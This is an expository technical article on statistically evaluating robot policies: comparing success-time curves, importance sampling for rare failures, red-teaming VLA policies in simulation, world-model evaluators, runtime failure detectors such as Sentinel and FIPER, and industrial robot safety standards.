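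Which policy performs better can also depend on the camera position. GR00T beat π0.5 by 7 points when the outer camera and the target tote were on the same side, but trailed it by 9 when they were on opposite sides. GR00T lost 22 points in the opposite-side layout, while ACT and SmolVLA lost only 4.0 and 2.6. Arkhangelskiy therefore considers blind, random rotation of the policies within one session the most useful part of the protocol. Each policy ran about equally often in both layouts.

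### Comparing whole curves

To test whether two policies differ, Arkhangelskiy plots the share of items each has placed over time and uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest vertical gap between the two curves. If one policy has placed 45% of items by 20 seconds, the other has placed 30%, and the gap is never wider, the distance is 0.15. The test averages this distance over the four objects. It then pools both policies' episodes, repeatedly draws two random groups from the pool, and records how often the average distance between the groups is at least as large as the one observed between the policies. It draws whole episodes because items within an episode are correlated.

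The tests distinguished SmolVLA from the other three policies, and ACT from both π0.5 and GR00T. They could not distinguish π0.5 from GR00T. Arkhangelskiy estimates that doing so would take about 45 episodes per object. Arkhangelskiy also drew smaller samples from the recorded data to see how few trials would be enough. The KS test detected the difference between GR00T and ACT at least 80% of the time with 25 episodes per object, and between π0.5 and ACT with 30. Tests based on success within 30 or 60 seconds never reached an 80% detection rate on these pairs.

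Arkhangelskiy concludes that the KS test needs about 30 times fewer trials than a success-or-failure test. It plausibly does need fewer, but a factor of 30 is too high. The factor comes from comparing the KS test on curves whose largest gaps averaged 12 to 18 points with a success-or-failure test used to detect a 5-point difference. By the inverse-square rule, detecting a 15-point difference takes about a ninth as many trials as detecting a 5-point one. The paper's trial count for the success-or-failure test also seems to be twice what its formula gives. The KS test's detection rates are probably too high as well, because the paper treats the gaps in the sample as the true gaps, and chance tends to widen the largest gap between two curves.

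Arkhangelskiy checked the test on groups that did not truly differ, such as random splits of one policy's episodes. At a nominal 5% significance level, the test produced false positives in 4.2% to 7.8% of cases. The average was 6.0%, slightly above the nominal level.

A KS result also doesn't show which policy is better. When the curves cross, one policy is faster on easy items and the other finishes more items, and the owner has to decide which matters more. Arkhangelskiy uses a separate summary, such as the average time, to decide which policy is better. The results for the four policies also reflect default training settings, which each developer could probably have improved on.

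### What graded scores and speed leave out

Graded scores are a useful way to save trials only if they reflect what the owner cares about. Suppose a task has five equally weighted subgoals. Policy X always completes exactly four of them, while policy Y completes all five 60% of the time and none otherwise. X averages 0.8 and Y averages 0.6, so a tester using N-SCORE would quickly conclude that X is better, even though its success rate is zero. That is correct for average progress but useless to an owner who needs finished work. Testers should choose the subgoals and their weights before the trials, and still report the success rate.

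A difference in speed is even weaker evidence about rare, severe failures. In a time-to-success curve, all hard failures look the same, whether the robot dropped a towel on the floor or the operator stopped it just before a collision. A failure that happens once in 4,000 trials moves the end of the curve by 0.025 percentage points, which no test of this size could detect. Even safety stops were too few for a useful comparison. Arkhangelskiy reports ACT's rate as 2.0% of episodes, or about three stops, in the main results and as zero in an appendix.

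Sequential tests can't overcome this shortage of events. In N-SCORE, one pair of trials can at most double the product, so reaching 20 takes at least five pairs in which only the old policy fails. If the old policy breaks a part once in 4,000 trials and the new one never does, five breakages take an average of 20,000 trials of each policy.

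## Can simulation and targeted search reveal rare failures with fewer physical trials?

Measuring how often a one-in-4,000 failure occurs takes tens of thousands of trials if testers wait for it to happen by chance. They can find failures faster by running more trials in conditions where the robot is likely to fail, or by replacing most physical trials with simulated ones. Showing that failures are rare is much harder with these methods, because it also requires evidence about the conditions that looked safe.

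### Why plain sampling is slow

In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot, walking over bumps. Its policy failed in about 0.036% of runs, or about once every 2,800 runs on average. At that rate, 100 failures take about 280,000 runs, which would keep a physical robot working non-stop for more than six months at one run a minute.

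Testers need about 100 failures to estimate a failure rate with a typical error of about 10% of the rate. With only four failures, the typical error is about 50% of the rate.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the test and then corrects for having done so. The tester picks situations from a distribution $q$ that contains more risky ones than the operating distribution $P$, and gives each trial a weight:

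$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i F_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{P(s_i)}{q(s_i)}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of trials, $F_i$ is 1 if trial $i$ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and $s_i$ is the situation in that trial. If a situation is 50 times as common in the test as in use, a failure in it counts as one fiftieth of a failure. On average, the weights exactly cancel the oversampling.

Suppose 99% of the parts a robot handles are matte and 1% are shiny. It never drops a matte part but drops 3.6% of the shiny ones, so its overall failure rate is 0.036%, the same as the Go2's. A tester runs 1,000 trials, half of them with shiny parts:

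| | Matte parts | Shiny parts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of parts in use | 99% | 1% |
| Share of parts in the test | 50% | 50% |
| Weight per failure | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| Expected failures in 500 trials | 0 | 18 |

The estimate is $18 \times 0.02 / 1{,}000 = 0.036\%$, with a typical error of about 23% of that rate. A plain test would need about 51,000 trials to be as precise.

The reduction in trials depends on the matte parts being safe. By the rule of three, 500 matte trials without a failure can't exclude a matte failure rate of 0.6%, which would make the overall rate more than 16 times the estimate. A single matte failure would raise the estimate from 0.036% to 0.23%. The tester therefore needs another reason to believe that the robot doesn't drop matte parts.

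With only two conditions, the tester could also measure each failure rate separately and combine them. Importance sampling is more useful when situations differ in many ways at once, such as friction, lighting and the position of each object. The ideal $q$ would include only the situations that lead to failure, in proportion to how often they occur, but constructing it would require already knowing the overall failure rate.

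A poor choice of $q$ can make the estimate worse than plain sampling. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* that the estimate can have infinite variance even if $q$ covers all the failures. This can happen if some failures occur far less often in testing than in use, so that their weights have no upper limit.

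Long tasks add to the problem. If the tester changes the conditions at every step, the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. A 30-step run has a weight of about 240 if each step has a weight of 1.2, but about 0.001 if each step has a weight of 0.8, so a few runs can determine the whole estimate.

In *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) reduce this difficulty by assuming that failures vary in far fewer ways than the conditions do. They tested the idea on three simulated systems, including a diving F-16 jet with 202 random disturbances. In all five set-ups, a version of their method had the smallest error.

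### A risk model that chooses the tests

To choose $q$, He and colleagues used what they call a criticality world model. Unlike most world models, it doesn't predict future images or movements. It is a small neural network that scores how likely a situation is to end in failure. They used it to improve a policy as well as to test it:

1. They run the policy and record which runs fail.
2. They train the risk model on these outcomes.
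3. They use its scores to collect more data from risky situations, and train a specialist policy on that data.
4. During use, a switch gives control to the specialist when the risk score is high and to the original policy otherwise.

In the test, situations with high scores come up more often. A small share $\varepsilon$ of the draws ignores the scores, so that each of the $M$ situations in the pool has some chance of selection:

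$$q(s) = \frac{\varepsilon}{M} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{k(s)}{K}.$$

Here $k(s)$ increases with the risk score, and $K$ is the sum of $k(s)$ over the whole pool. For the Go2, the pool held 10,000 combinations of a bump's position, radius and height. The robot failed if it fell, took a hard hit to its body or thigh, got stuck or ran out of time.

The improved system reduced the estimated failure rate from 0.0358% to 0.0147%, based on about 120,000 weighted runs for each version. Nearly half of this reduction came from a change made after training, which lowered the risk score at which the specialist took over.

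In a plain test of 120,000 runs, the original policy would have failed about 43 times. In the weighted test it failed at least 681 times, counting only the matched runs in which the improved system succeeded. In another 335 matched runs, only the improved system failed, so the improvement came with some new failures. These counts aren't failure rates, because the weighted test contained so much risky ground.

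He and colleagues also tested a physical arm that puts a banana on a plate. They estimated from 50 weighted trials that the failure rate fell from 11.2% (95% interval 6.2% to 16.7%) to 3.7% (1.3% to 6.6%). A plain test would need about 140 trials to measure the first rate as precisely. This suggests that the method can usefully reduce the number of trials on real hardware, though the arm's failure rates were hundreds of times higher than the simulated Go2's.

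The intervals for the arm may be too narrow. The weights were so uneven that, by a standard measure, the 50 trials were equivalent to only about 12 equally weighted ones. The team calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the recorded trials, which can't account for a heavily weighted failure that never occurred in those trials.

Using one model for training, switching and testing also carries a risk. If the model wrongly scores a situation as safe, the specialist gets little training on it, the switch leaves the original policy in control, and the test seldom includes it.

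### Certifying safe starting states

A weighted estimate can also give an upper limit on the failure rate. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) start with a set of states that a simplified model classifies as safe, such as the combinations of speed and distance from which a car can brake in time. They then use a more realistic simulation to estimate how often the car would crash from those states.

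A statistical model first chooses starting states near the apparent boundary between success and failure, and uses the results to outline a failure-prone region. The test then draws a share $\alpha$ of its starting states from this region and the rest from the ordinary distribution. Because of the ordinary share, no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. With confidence $1-\beta$, the failure rate is then at most

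$$\bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha},$$

where $\bar Z$ is the weighted failure estimate and $\hat V$ is the variance of the weighted results.

In the braking example, the simplified model assumed that the car could slow down by 8 metres per second every second, but the simulation allowed only 3. The true failure rate was about 0.85%. The gap between the upper limit and the true rate shrank roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of runs, compared with $1/\sqrt{N}$ for plain sampling. Ten times as many runs therefore cut the gap by a factor of about ten instead of about three.

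The gain was smaller for a simulated drone with 12 state variables. The true failure rate was about 1.37%. After a million runs, the weighted limit was 1.38% and the ordinary limit was 1.43%. Neither example involved physical trials.

If a test finds no failures, the weighted method gives a worse guarantee than plain sampling. The first two terms of the formula are then zero, and with 95% confidence and $\alpha = 0.5$, the last term is about $17/N$, compared with $3/N$ for a plain test. A more exact calculation would reduce 17 to about 6, but no choice of $q$ can bring it below 3 without an assumption about where failures can occur. Targeting therefore helps to measure failures that occur in the test, but not to certify a policy that never fails in it.

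### Finding failures without measuring a rate

Stress testing and red teaming search for conditions in which a policy fails. They don't need weights or an operating distribution, because they aren't meant to estimate how often failures happen.

*ROBOGATE* (2026) searches over eight properties of a pick-and-place task, including friction, object mass and the number of obstacles, and concentrates on the boundary between success and failure. It also partly accounts for severity, since it allows no collisions but treats timeouts only as poor performance.

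*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searches over 25 numbers that set colours and the positions of objects, the camera and the light. A program adjusts each scene so that the instruction still makes sense. For example, if the robot has to pick up the bowl next to the plate, the bowl must stay near the plate. The policy then runs four times in each scene, and the search keeps scenes with at least one failure and one success.

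Their method, Q-DEG, looks for variety as well as failures. They compared it with random changes and with a search that only tries to cause failures. These are the success rates of the original policies when they ran again in the scenes each search had found:

| Policy | Standard tasks | Scenes from random changes | Scenes from failure-only search | Scenes from Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 97% | 29% | 28% | 55% |
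| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 56% | 46% | 47% |
| π0.5 | 98% | 77% | 55% | 38% |

None of these numbers is a failure rate for real use, because nobody knows how often a robot would meet such scenes. They also can't be used to rank the policies, since each search targeted the weaknesses of one policy.

The number of failure scenes a search finds is also weak evidence that it has found unusually hard ones. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time in every scene. A search that runs each of 800 scenes four times and lists those with at least one failure would list about 275, even though none is harder than the rest.

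The scenes are more useful for repairing the policy. Zhao and colleagues trained π0.5 further on its own successful runs in the scenes Q-DEG had found. Its success rate rose from 38% to 82% in similar scenes left out of the training, but fell from 98.4% to 95.6% on the standard tasks.

A simulator can also guide a search on a physical robot. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) combine many simulated runs with a few runs of the system under test to learn where the simulator's predictions are wrong. They tested how well a physical Go2 robot followed commands to move at various speeds, using 30 runs for each search method. About 60% of the runs their method chose were failures, compared with 50% for an older method, and only their method found the most severe failures. They repeated this comparison only twice.

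The simulator's successes also need checking. In a test that used one simulator to predict results in another, Parashar and colleagues found scenes in which an arm grasped a can in the first simulator but missed it in the second. A tester who retried only the first simulator's failures would have missed these cases.

A method can also choose physical trials to map a policy's performance. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) does this across camera viewpoints, table heights and object positions, using 100 trials in total. Such a map can reveal a bad camera position, but a failure that occurs once in 4,000 trials would probably not appear in it.

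### SureSim: many simulated trials and a few pairs

Simulated trials can also help to estimate a real success rate. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present a method called SureSim that uses a small number of paired trials to correct a large simulation. In each pair, the physical robot and its simulated copy attempt the same task from the same starting arrangement. In its simplest form, the estimate is

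$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i),$$

where $f$ is a simulated score and $Y$ is a physical one. The first term is the average of $N$ simulated trials. The second is the average difference between the physical and simulated results in $n$ pairs.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 separate paired trials, the real robot succeeds 40 times and the simulated one 44 times. The correction is $(40-44)/50$, or minus 8 percentage points, so the estimated real success rate is 82%. The physical trials alone would give 80%. The corrected estimate is higher because the simulated robot did slightly worse in the paired trials (88%) than in the 1,000 trials (90%), which suggests that the paired trials were a little harder than average.

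The correction removes the simulator's bias on average but adds random error. If real and simulated scores have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$, their difference has a variance of $2(1-\rho)\sigma^2$, so simulation helps only if $\rho$ is above 0.5. Even a simulator with the right average score doesn't help unless it also predicts which arrangements the robot will fail in.

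Badithela and colleagues tested this with a real arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made 3D models from photographs, scanned the background and matched the simulated cameras to the real ones. They scored partial progress from 0 to 1 and used 60 pairs in each test. For the diffusion policy, which they had trained only to move a tomato, each physical score was an average of five runs.

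| Policy | Correlation within pairs | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | none |

The last two rows differ only in whether they include the hardest starting position. The simulator correctly predicted that this position was harder than the others, but not which objects π0 would fail to move from the easier positions. Simulation therefore saved trials only when the tests included this obvious difference in difficulty.

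More simulation helps only up to a point. Badithela and colleagues used up to 50,000 simulated trials, reusing about 2,100 virtual objects, but SureSim had almost stopped improving by 5,000. Beyond that, nearly all the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs.

### Do simulators predict real results?

A physics simulator calculates how objects move and touch. A video world model is a neural network, trained on recordings, that predicts what the robot's cameras will see after each command. In a test, the policy receives a starting image and issues commands, the model generates the next images from those commands, and the policy uses those images to choose its next commands. A person or a vision-language model then judges the resulting video. This method avoids building a 3D copy of each scene, but the generated objects may not obey physics.

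Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, compared policies' scores in a physics simulator with their real-world scores from RoboArena. The four policies ranked in the same order in both, but this would happen by chance once in 24 times, so it is modest evidence. The correlation between the scores was 0.68. The simulated tasks mostly involve moving rigid objects on a table and leave out cloth, cables and bags.

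Video world models have produced higher correlations with real success rates. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88, using 20 physical and 50 generated trials per policy. *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95 for three policies on four tasks.

The highest figure, 0.983, comes from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), which compares six policies in 90 matched sessions. But its world model received each policy's commands in advance, so the policy could not react to the generated images. If the commands came from recordings of the physical sessions, as the matching suggests, the result shows that the model can reproduce past trials, but a developer who wants to avoid physical trials needs it to predict new ones.

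Predicted success rates can also be wrong even when they correlate highly with the real ones. A model that added 20 percentage points to every policy's success rate would still have a correlation of 1. Predicted rates do tend to be too high. Both world models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks easier than they were in reality.

One cause is that world models can show a failed attempt succeeding. When a gripper misses an object, the next generated image may show the object in the gripper anyway. *DreamTrue* (2026) measured this effect by comparing generated videos with a physics simulator. According to the line fitted to a baseline model's results, a policy that never succeeded would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. Further training reduced the average error in the success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. An error of that size would still be far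 too large to check a 99% success rate, where the failure rate is only one percentage point.

World models can also rank policies in the wrong order. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested three policies on 17 tasks and reduced the number of calculation steps used to generate each image. With only two steps, some world models ranked Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of the real order.

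A world model that ranks existing policies correctly may still give inaccurate results for a new one. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a new policy may reach situations the model hasn't learned, or exploit the model's errors. This matters most if developers train a policy to score well in the same world model they use to test it.

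*GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that a world model should preserve the ranking, successes and risk profile of real policies. Most published comparisons concern ranking and success. A world model could accurately predict every policy's average success rate and still miss a failure that happens once in 4,000 trials and breaks an expensive part.

### What more simulation cannot fix

Both approaches depend on knowing the operating distribution. In the parts example, the tester assumed that 1% of parts were shiny. If the true share is 3%, the failure rate is 0.108% instead of 0.036%, and running more trials with the wrong weights makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. Testers can estimate the shares from records of the robot's work, but those records cover the rarest conditions worst. DNV, which took part in the work on safe starting states, says that this kind of certificate holds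 only if the operating distribution and the simulator are realistic enough.

A search also can't find a failure whose cause is missing from the simulator. In Gervet and colleagues' tests in real homes, most of the best system's failures came from depth-sensor errors that the simulator didn't include. A search could likewise miss failures caused by a slippery bag or a reflection from a shiny part if the simulator doesn't model them accurately.

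Paired physical trials can reveal such gaps, but only if there are enough of them. Suppose a robot and its simulated copy both succeed in all $n$ pairs, and a million further simulated trials also succeed. If the real robot has a failure rate of $r$ from a cause that the simulator lacks, the chance that the pairs contain no such failure is $(1-r)^n$, which is about 5% when $r = 3/n$. The simulated trials provide no evidence about this cause, so testers can't rule out a real failure rate of about $3/n$, or 5% with 60 pairs. To certify 99.9% reliability, they need about 3,000 physical trials, the same as without a simulator.

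Simulation can reduce the number of physical trials needed to bound the failure rate only if we assume something about the simulator. Suppose that whenever the real robot would fail, its simulated copy fails at least half the time. The real failure rate is then at most twice the simulated one. If 100,000 simulated trials produced no failures, we could say with 95% confidence that the simulated rate is below 0.003% and the real one is below 0.006%.

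To check the assumption, testers need real failures to compare with the simulation. Reproducing five out of five independent failures in the simulator would support the assumption at 95% confidence. But if the robot fails once in 10,000 trials, collecting five failures would take about 50,000 physical trials. Testers could get failures faster by using an older policy or harder conditions, but they would then have to assume that the simulator reproduces rare failures as well as common ones.

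## Can failure detectors or safety systems reduce what must be certified?

If no practical test can show that a policy almost never fails, engineers can add a simpler system that catches its failures before they do harm. Suppose a robot that fills medicine orders picks the wrong pack once in 1,000 trials, and a barcode scanner misses one wrong pack in 1,000. A wrong pack then reaches a patient about once in a million orders. If testers accept a 5% risk of error, certifying the policy alone at that level would take about 3 million failure-free trials. Certifying the policy and the scanner separately would take about 3,700 failure-free trials of each, with the 5% risk split between the two claims.

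The scanner is easy to certify because testers can scan thousands of wrong packs in an afternoon. They only have to assume that it detects the robot's own mistakes equally well. A detector that has to recognise any failure of a learned policy is much harder to test, because testers must first collect many failures.

### Two checks in Sentinel

A runtime failure detector is software that monitors a trial and raises an alarm if the policy seems to be failing. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced a detector called Sentinel, which runs two checks in parallel.

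The first check looks for erratic behaviour. Suppose a policy predicts 16 commands, carries out 8 and then predicts 16 more. The last 8 commands of the old chunk cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one, so a policy that is working normally should roughly agree with itself. A failing policy may plan to pass an obstacle on the left, then on the right, then on the left again. Two single predictions can also differ by chance when both routes are fine, so Sentinel draws a batch of possible chunks each time and compares the batches. It adds up the differences during the trial:

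$$\eta = \sum_i D(\text{old}_i, \text{new}_i),$$

where $D$ is a statistical distance between the old and new predictions for the commands that overlap. If $\eta$ passes a threshold $\gamma$, Sentinel stops the robot.

A policy can also fail while acting consistently, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. To detect these failures, a vision-language model assesses whether the robot is still making progress, using the video and a prompt that gives the task description, the elapsed time and the time limit.

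In simulated tests where most failures were of this consistent kind, the first check caught only 44% of them. The two checks together caught 93%, but raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. On a real robot that pushed a chair to a table, Sentinel caught all 10 failed runs and raised one false alarm in 10 successful ones. With only 10 failures tested, the true detection rate could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence.

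A simpler detector raises an alarm whenever the camera images look unfamiliar. Agia and colleagues tried three such detectors on a simulated box-closing task with boxes of unusual sizes. The policy succeeded in 41% of these runs, but all three detectors flagged every success as a failure.

### Why the guarantee covers only false alarms

Sentinel's threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method that turns a set of past scores into a limit with a known error rate. Suppose the policy completes 19 successful runs and the engineers set the threshold at the highest score. If a 20th successful run takes place under the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score. The new run therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance, or 5%, of exceeding the threshold. The engineers don't need to know how the scores are distributed.

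Fewer calibration runs give a weaker guarantee. Agia and colleagues calibrated the chair-pushing detector on 10 successful runs, so even setting the alarm threshold at the highest of the 10 scores only limits false alarms to 1 in 11, or 9%. That limit is an average over possible calibration sets, and a particular set of 10 runs has about an 11% chance of producing a threshold that flags more than 20% of later successes.

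This argument doesn't use failed runs, so it can't limit how many failures the detector misses. A detector that ignored the robot and scored each run at random would meet the same guarantee. With a 5% limit, it would flag 5% of the successes and 5% of the failures. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that Sentinel has no formal guarantee of detecting failures, and that providing one would require failed runs as well as successful ones.

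### What FIPER's 91% means

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, set out to raise the alarm earlier. Their detector, FIPER, combines two signals:

- **Unfamiliar observations.** One small neural network learns to copy the outputs of another, using only images from successful runs. The copy gets worse on unfamiliar images, so the gap between the two outputs measures how unusual the scene is to the policy.
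- **Uncertain actions.** FIPER samples many possible chunks and measures their entropy, or how widely the commands scatter. A policy that could go either left or right produces two tight clusters and has low entropy. A policy that doesn't know what to do produces commands all over the place.

FIPER adds up each signal over a short recent window and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds. A strange scene therefore causes no alarm if the policy's uncertainty stays below its threshold.

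Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, pushing a chair and folding a rope into a pretzel shape. The headline result is that it predicted 91% of failures, but the result depends heavily on how they set the thresholds:

| Type of threshold | Failures caught | Successes flagged by mistake | Average time of alarm, as a share of the time limit | Covered by the guarantee? |
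|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate quantile at each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% | No |
| Conformal band that changes over time | 72% | 16% | 47% | Yes |
| Conformal constant | 59% | 13% | 45% | Yes |

The 91% figure comes from the one type of threshold that the conformal guarantee doesn't cover, and that threshold raised a false alarm in about a third of successful runs. The other two types also raised false alarms more often than their nominal rate, which averaged 5.5% over the settings tested. This is probably because the guarantee holds only for conditions like those of the calibration runs, and many of the test runs had altered objects or starting positions. Römer and colleagues picked the threshold type and window length that gave the best overall results on these same five tasks, so the detector may do worse on a new task. Even among these five, its balanced accuracy ranged from 66% on sorting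 blocks to 96% on pushing the chair.

They tested only policies trained for a single task. Newer detectors for VLAs use signals from inside the model. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on a method that trains a small network to predict failure from a VLA's internal activations, using runs labelled as successes or failures. *SAFECAST* changes the training and calibration data so that the detector works better when conditions shift. *FailureSpot* (2026) still sets its threshold on successful runs, so its conformal guarantee has the same gap.

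### How much testing a detector saves

If a policy fails with probability $f$ and a detector catches a share $d$ of the failures, the rate of uncaught failures is $f(1-d)$. For example, if a policy fails in 1% of trials and the detector catches 91% of those failures, the robot fails without warning in 0.09% of trials, or slightly less than once in 1,000.

Testers who count on a detector to lower the failure rate have to show that it catches as many failures as they claim. Even to claim 90% detection at 95% confidence, the zero-failure test requires the detector to catch 29 failures out of 29. A policy that fails 1% of the time needs about 2,900 trials to produce that many failures. With 90% of them caught, the rate of uncaught failures would be 0.1%. But testers could show directly, at the same confidence, that this rate is below 0.1% by running the policy and detector together for 2,995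 trials without an uncaught failure. They wouldn't need to know how often the policy fails or what share of failures the detector catches. So if testers wait for failures to happen naturally, the detector makes the robot safer but saves almost no trials.

The saving comes from provoking failures. Suppose the testers find harder conditions in which the policy fails half the time, so that they can collect 36 failures in about 72 trials. If the detector catches all 36, and the policy completes 368 ordinary trials without a failure, these results together support an uncaught failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence. That takes about 440 trials instead of 2,995. But it assumes that the detector catches natural failures as often as provoked ones, which may not be true. FIPER, for example, processes images through the policy's own image encoder. If the encoder barely registers a transparent glass,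 the policy may knock it over and FIPER may not detect anything unusual.

False alarms also limit the benefit. In 1,000 trials of a policy that succeeds 99% of the time, a detector with FIPER's headline rates would catch about 9 of the 10 failures and interrupt nearly 350 successes. At one trial a minute, someone would have to handle about 170 alarms per eight-hour shift. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower in ordinary work, where fewer scenes are unusual, but even at 5%, the detector would raise more than five false alarms for every real one.

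### Enough warning and a safe response

An alarm helps only if the robot can still prevent the harm. A glass dropped from one metre hits the floor in less than half a second. Sentinel's first check can update only when the policy computes a new chunk. If that happens every half second, an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 25 cm between updates. The vision-language model took an average of 14 seconds to respond in 2024, so Agia and colleagues relied on it only for failures that develop slowly. They describe Sentinel as detecting failures while they occur, not predicting them.

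FIPER's alarms came 30% of the way to the time limit on average. An alarm at that point can come well after the failure, for example when a robot knocks over a bottle in the first few seconds. It is more useful to compare the time of the alarm with the time the failure began, and *FailureSpot* plots both.

The robot also needs a safe response to a detected failure. An arm above an empty table can stop safely, but a delivery robot that stops in the middle of a road creates a new danger. The response can also cause the worst of the harm, as when the Cruise taxi tried to pull over with a pedestrian underneath. If a share $s$ of the caught failures end safely, the rate of harmful failures is $f(1-ds)$. With a 1% failure rate, 91% detection and 80% safe endings, this rate is 0.27%, three times what it would be if every caught failure ended safely. Kim and colleagues list the step from measured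 uncertainty to intervention among the immature parts of robot safety research.

### Safety functions that ignore the policy

Industrial robots have long used protections that don't try to judge whether the task is going well. A separate safety controller watches a few physical quantities and overrides any command that would push them past a limit. ISO (2025), the international standards body, lists such functions in the third edition of ISO 10218-1, its safety standard for industrial robots. They include emergency stops, limits on speed and stopping distance, and two functions for robots that work near people:

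- **Speed and separation monitoring** slows or stops the robot when a person comes too close.
- **Power and force limiting** keeps any contact too gentle to injure.

A simplified version of the separation calculation shows why the policy doesn't matter. The robot has to stop before a person can reach it, so the minimum distance is

$$S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s.$$

Here $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot, $t_r$ is the time the system takes to react, $t_s$ is the time the robot takes to stop and $d_s$ is how far it moves while stopping. For a person walking at 1.6 m/s towards an arm moving at 1 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stop that takes 0.3 seconds and 15 cm, the distance is 0.89 metres. A real installation adds margins for sensor error. This result holds whatever commands the policy outputs and however often engineers retrain it, as long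 as the speed limit and the stopping performance stay the same.

The 2025 edition replaced one from 2011. It added cybersecurity requirements, two robot classes, a test of the maximum force that Class I robots can exert, and material from an earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people. A force-limited arm that is harmless with a padded gripper may be dangerous with a knife, so only a whole application can qualify as collaborative, and ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" in the standard.

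The standard's contents list has no section on how often a robot has to complete its task. The standard also applies only to workplaces that exclude the public, and it does not cover medical, healthcare, service or consumer robots, so a household robot needs other rules. ISO 13482 covers service robots, and by June 2026 a final draft of its second edition was in the approval phase. Work on the underlying injury data also continues. DIN's *Collaborative Safety* (2025), a project page from the German standards body, describes a planned standard on biomechanical thresholds for contact with robots.

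### Performance levels

A safety function can fail too, for instance if a sensor sticks. ISO 13849-1 grades the control systems behind these functions by how often they fail dangerously, meaning in a way that removes the protection. Certifico, a portal for technical documents, reproduces the limits for the five performance levels:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Minimum average time between them |
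|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 hours |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 100,000 hours |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | about 333,000 hours |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 1 million hours |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 10 million hours |

Engineers choose the required level by asking how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could get out of the way. Level e applies when the injury could be serious, people are often exposed and they could hardly avoid the hazard.

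Proving level d by running the system would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. Engineers calculate the level instead. As DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017) explains, the calculation uses the lifetimes of the components, the share of faults that self-tests detect and whether the system still works after a single fault. (DGUV is Germany's statutory accident insurance association.)

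A rough example shows how duplication achieves such low rates. Suppose two independent channels can each stop the robot, each fails dangerously once in a million hours, and a daily test finds any fault. The rate at which both fail on the same day is then about $10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 24$, or $2.4 \times 10^{-11}$, per hour. In practice, one cause such as overheating or contamination may disable both channels. If 2% of failures have such a shared cause, the rate rises to about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour, nearly a thousand times higher but still within level e. The standard therefore requires a duplicated design to score at least 65 points out of 100 for its measures against shared causes.

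This method doesn't work for a learned policy, because a neural network doesn't wear out over a known lifetime as a motor or relay does. It fails because of what it did or didn't learn, and no component data sheet gives the probability of that. DGUV classes software errors as systematic faults, which are present from the design stage and which developers have to prevent and control through the way they work. *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer et al., 2025) describes the current, fourth edition of the standard, from 2023.

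### Wrong medicines and falling humanoids

Safety functions reduce what testers have to show about the policy, but only for the harm they physically prevent. If separation monitoring keeps the arm away from people, testers don't need to certify that the policy is 99.9999% reliable at not hitting them. But a robot can put the wrong tablets in a patient's box while staying within every speed and force limit. Kim and colleagues define robot safety to include errors in the order of steps and in the meaning of an instruction, as well as collisions. For the medicine robot, the barcode scanner improves safety more than a force limit does. Where no such check exists, as with a dropped vase, the policy's own failure rate still has to be low enough.

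Most of these functions also rely on a robot being safe once it stops. An arm can lock its brakes, but a two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so cutting its power may drop it onto somebody. According to an ISO proposal, existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks don't cover this danger. The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. It was a working draft in June 2025, and a year later ISO had started a consultation on a committee draft. The standard excludes homes and other places open to the public, and a second part will deal with complete installations.

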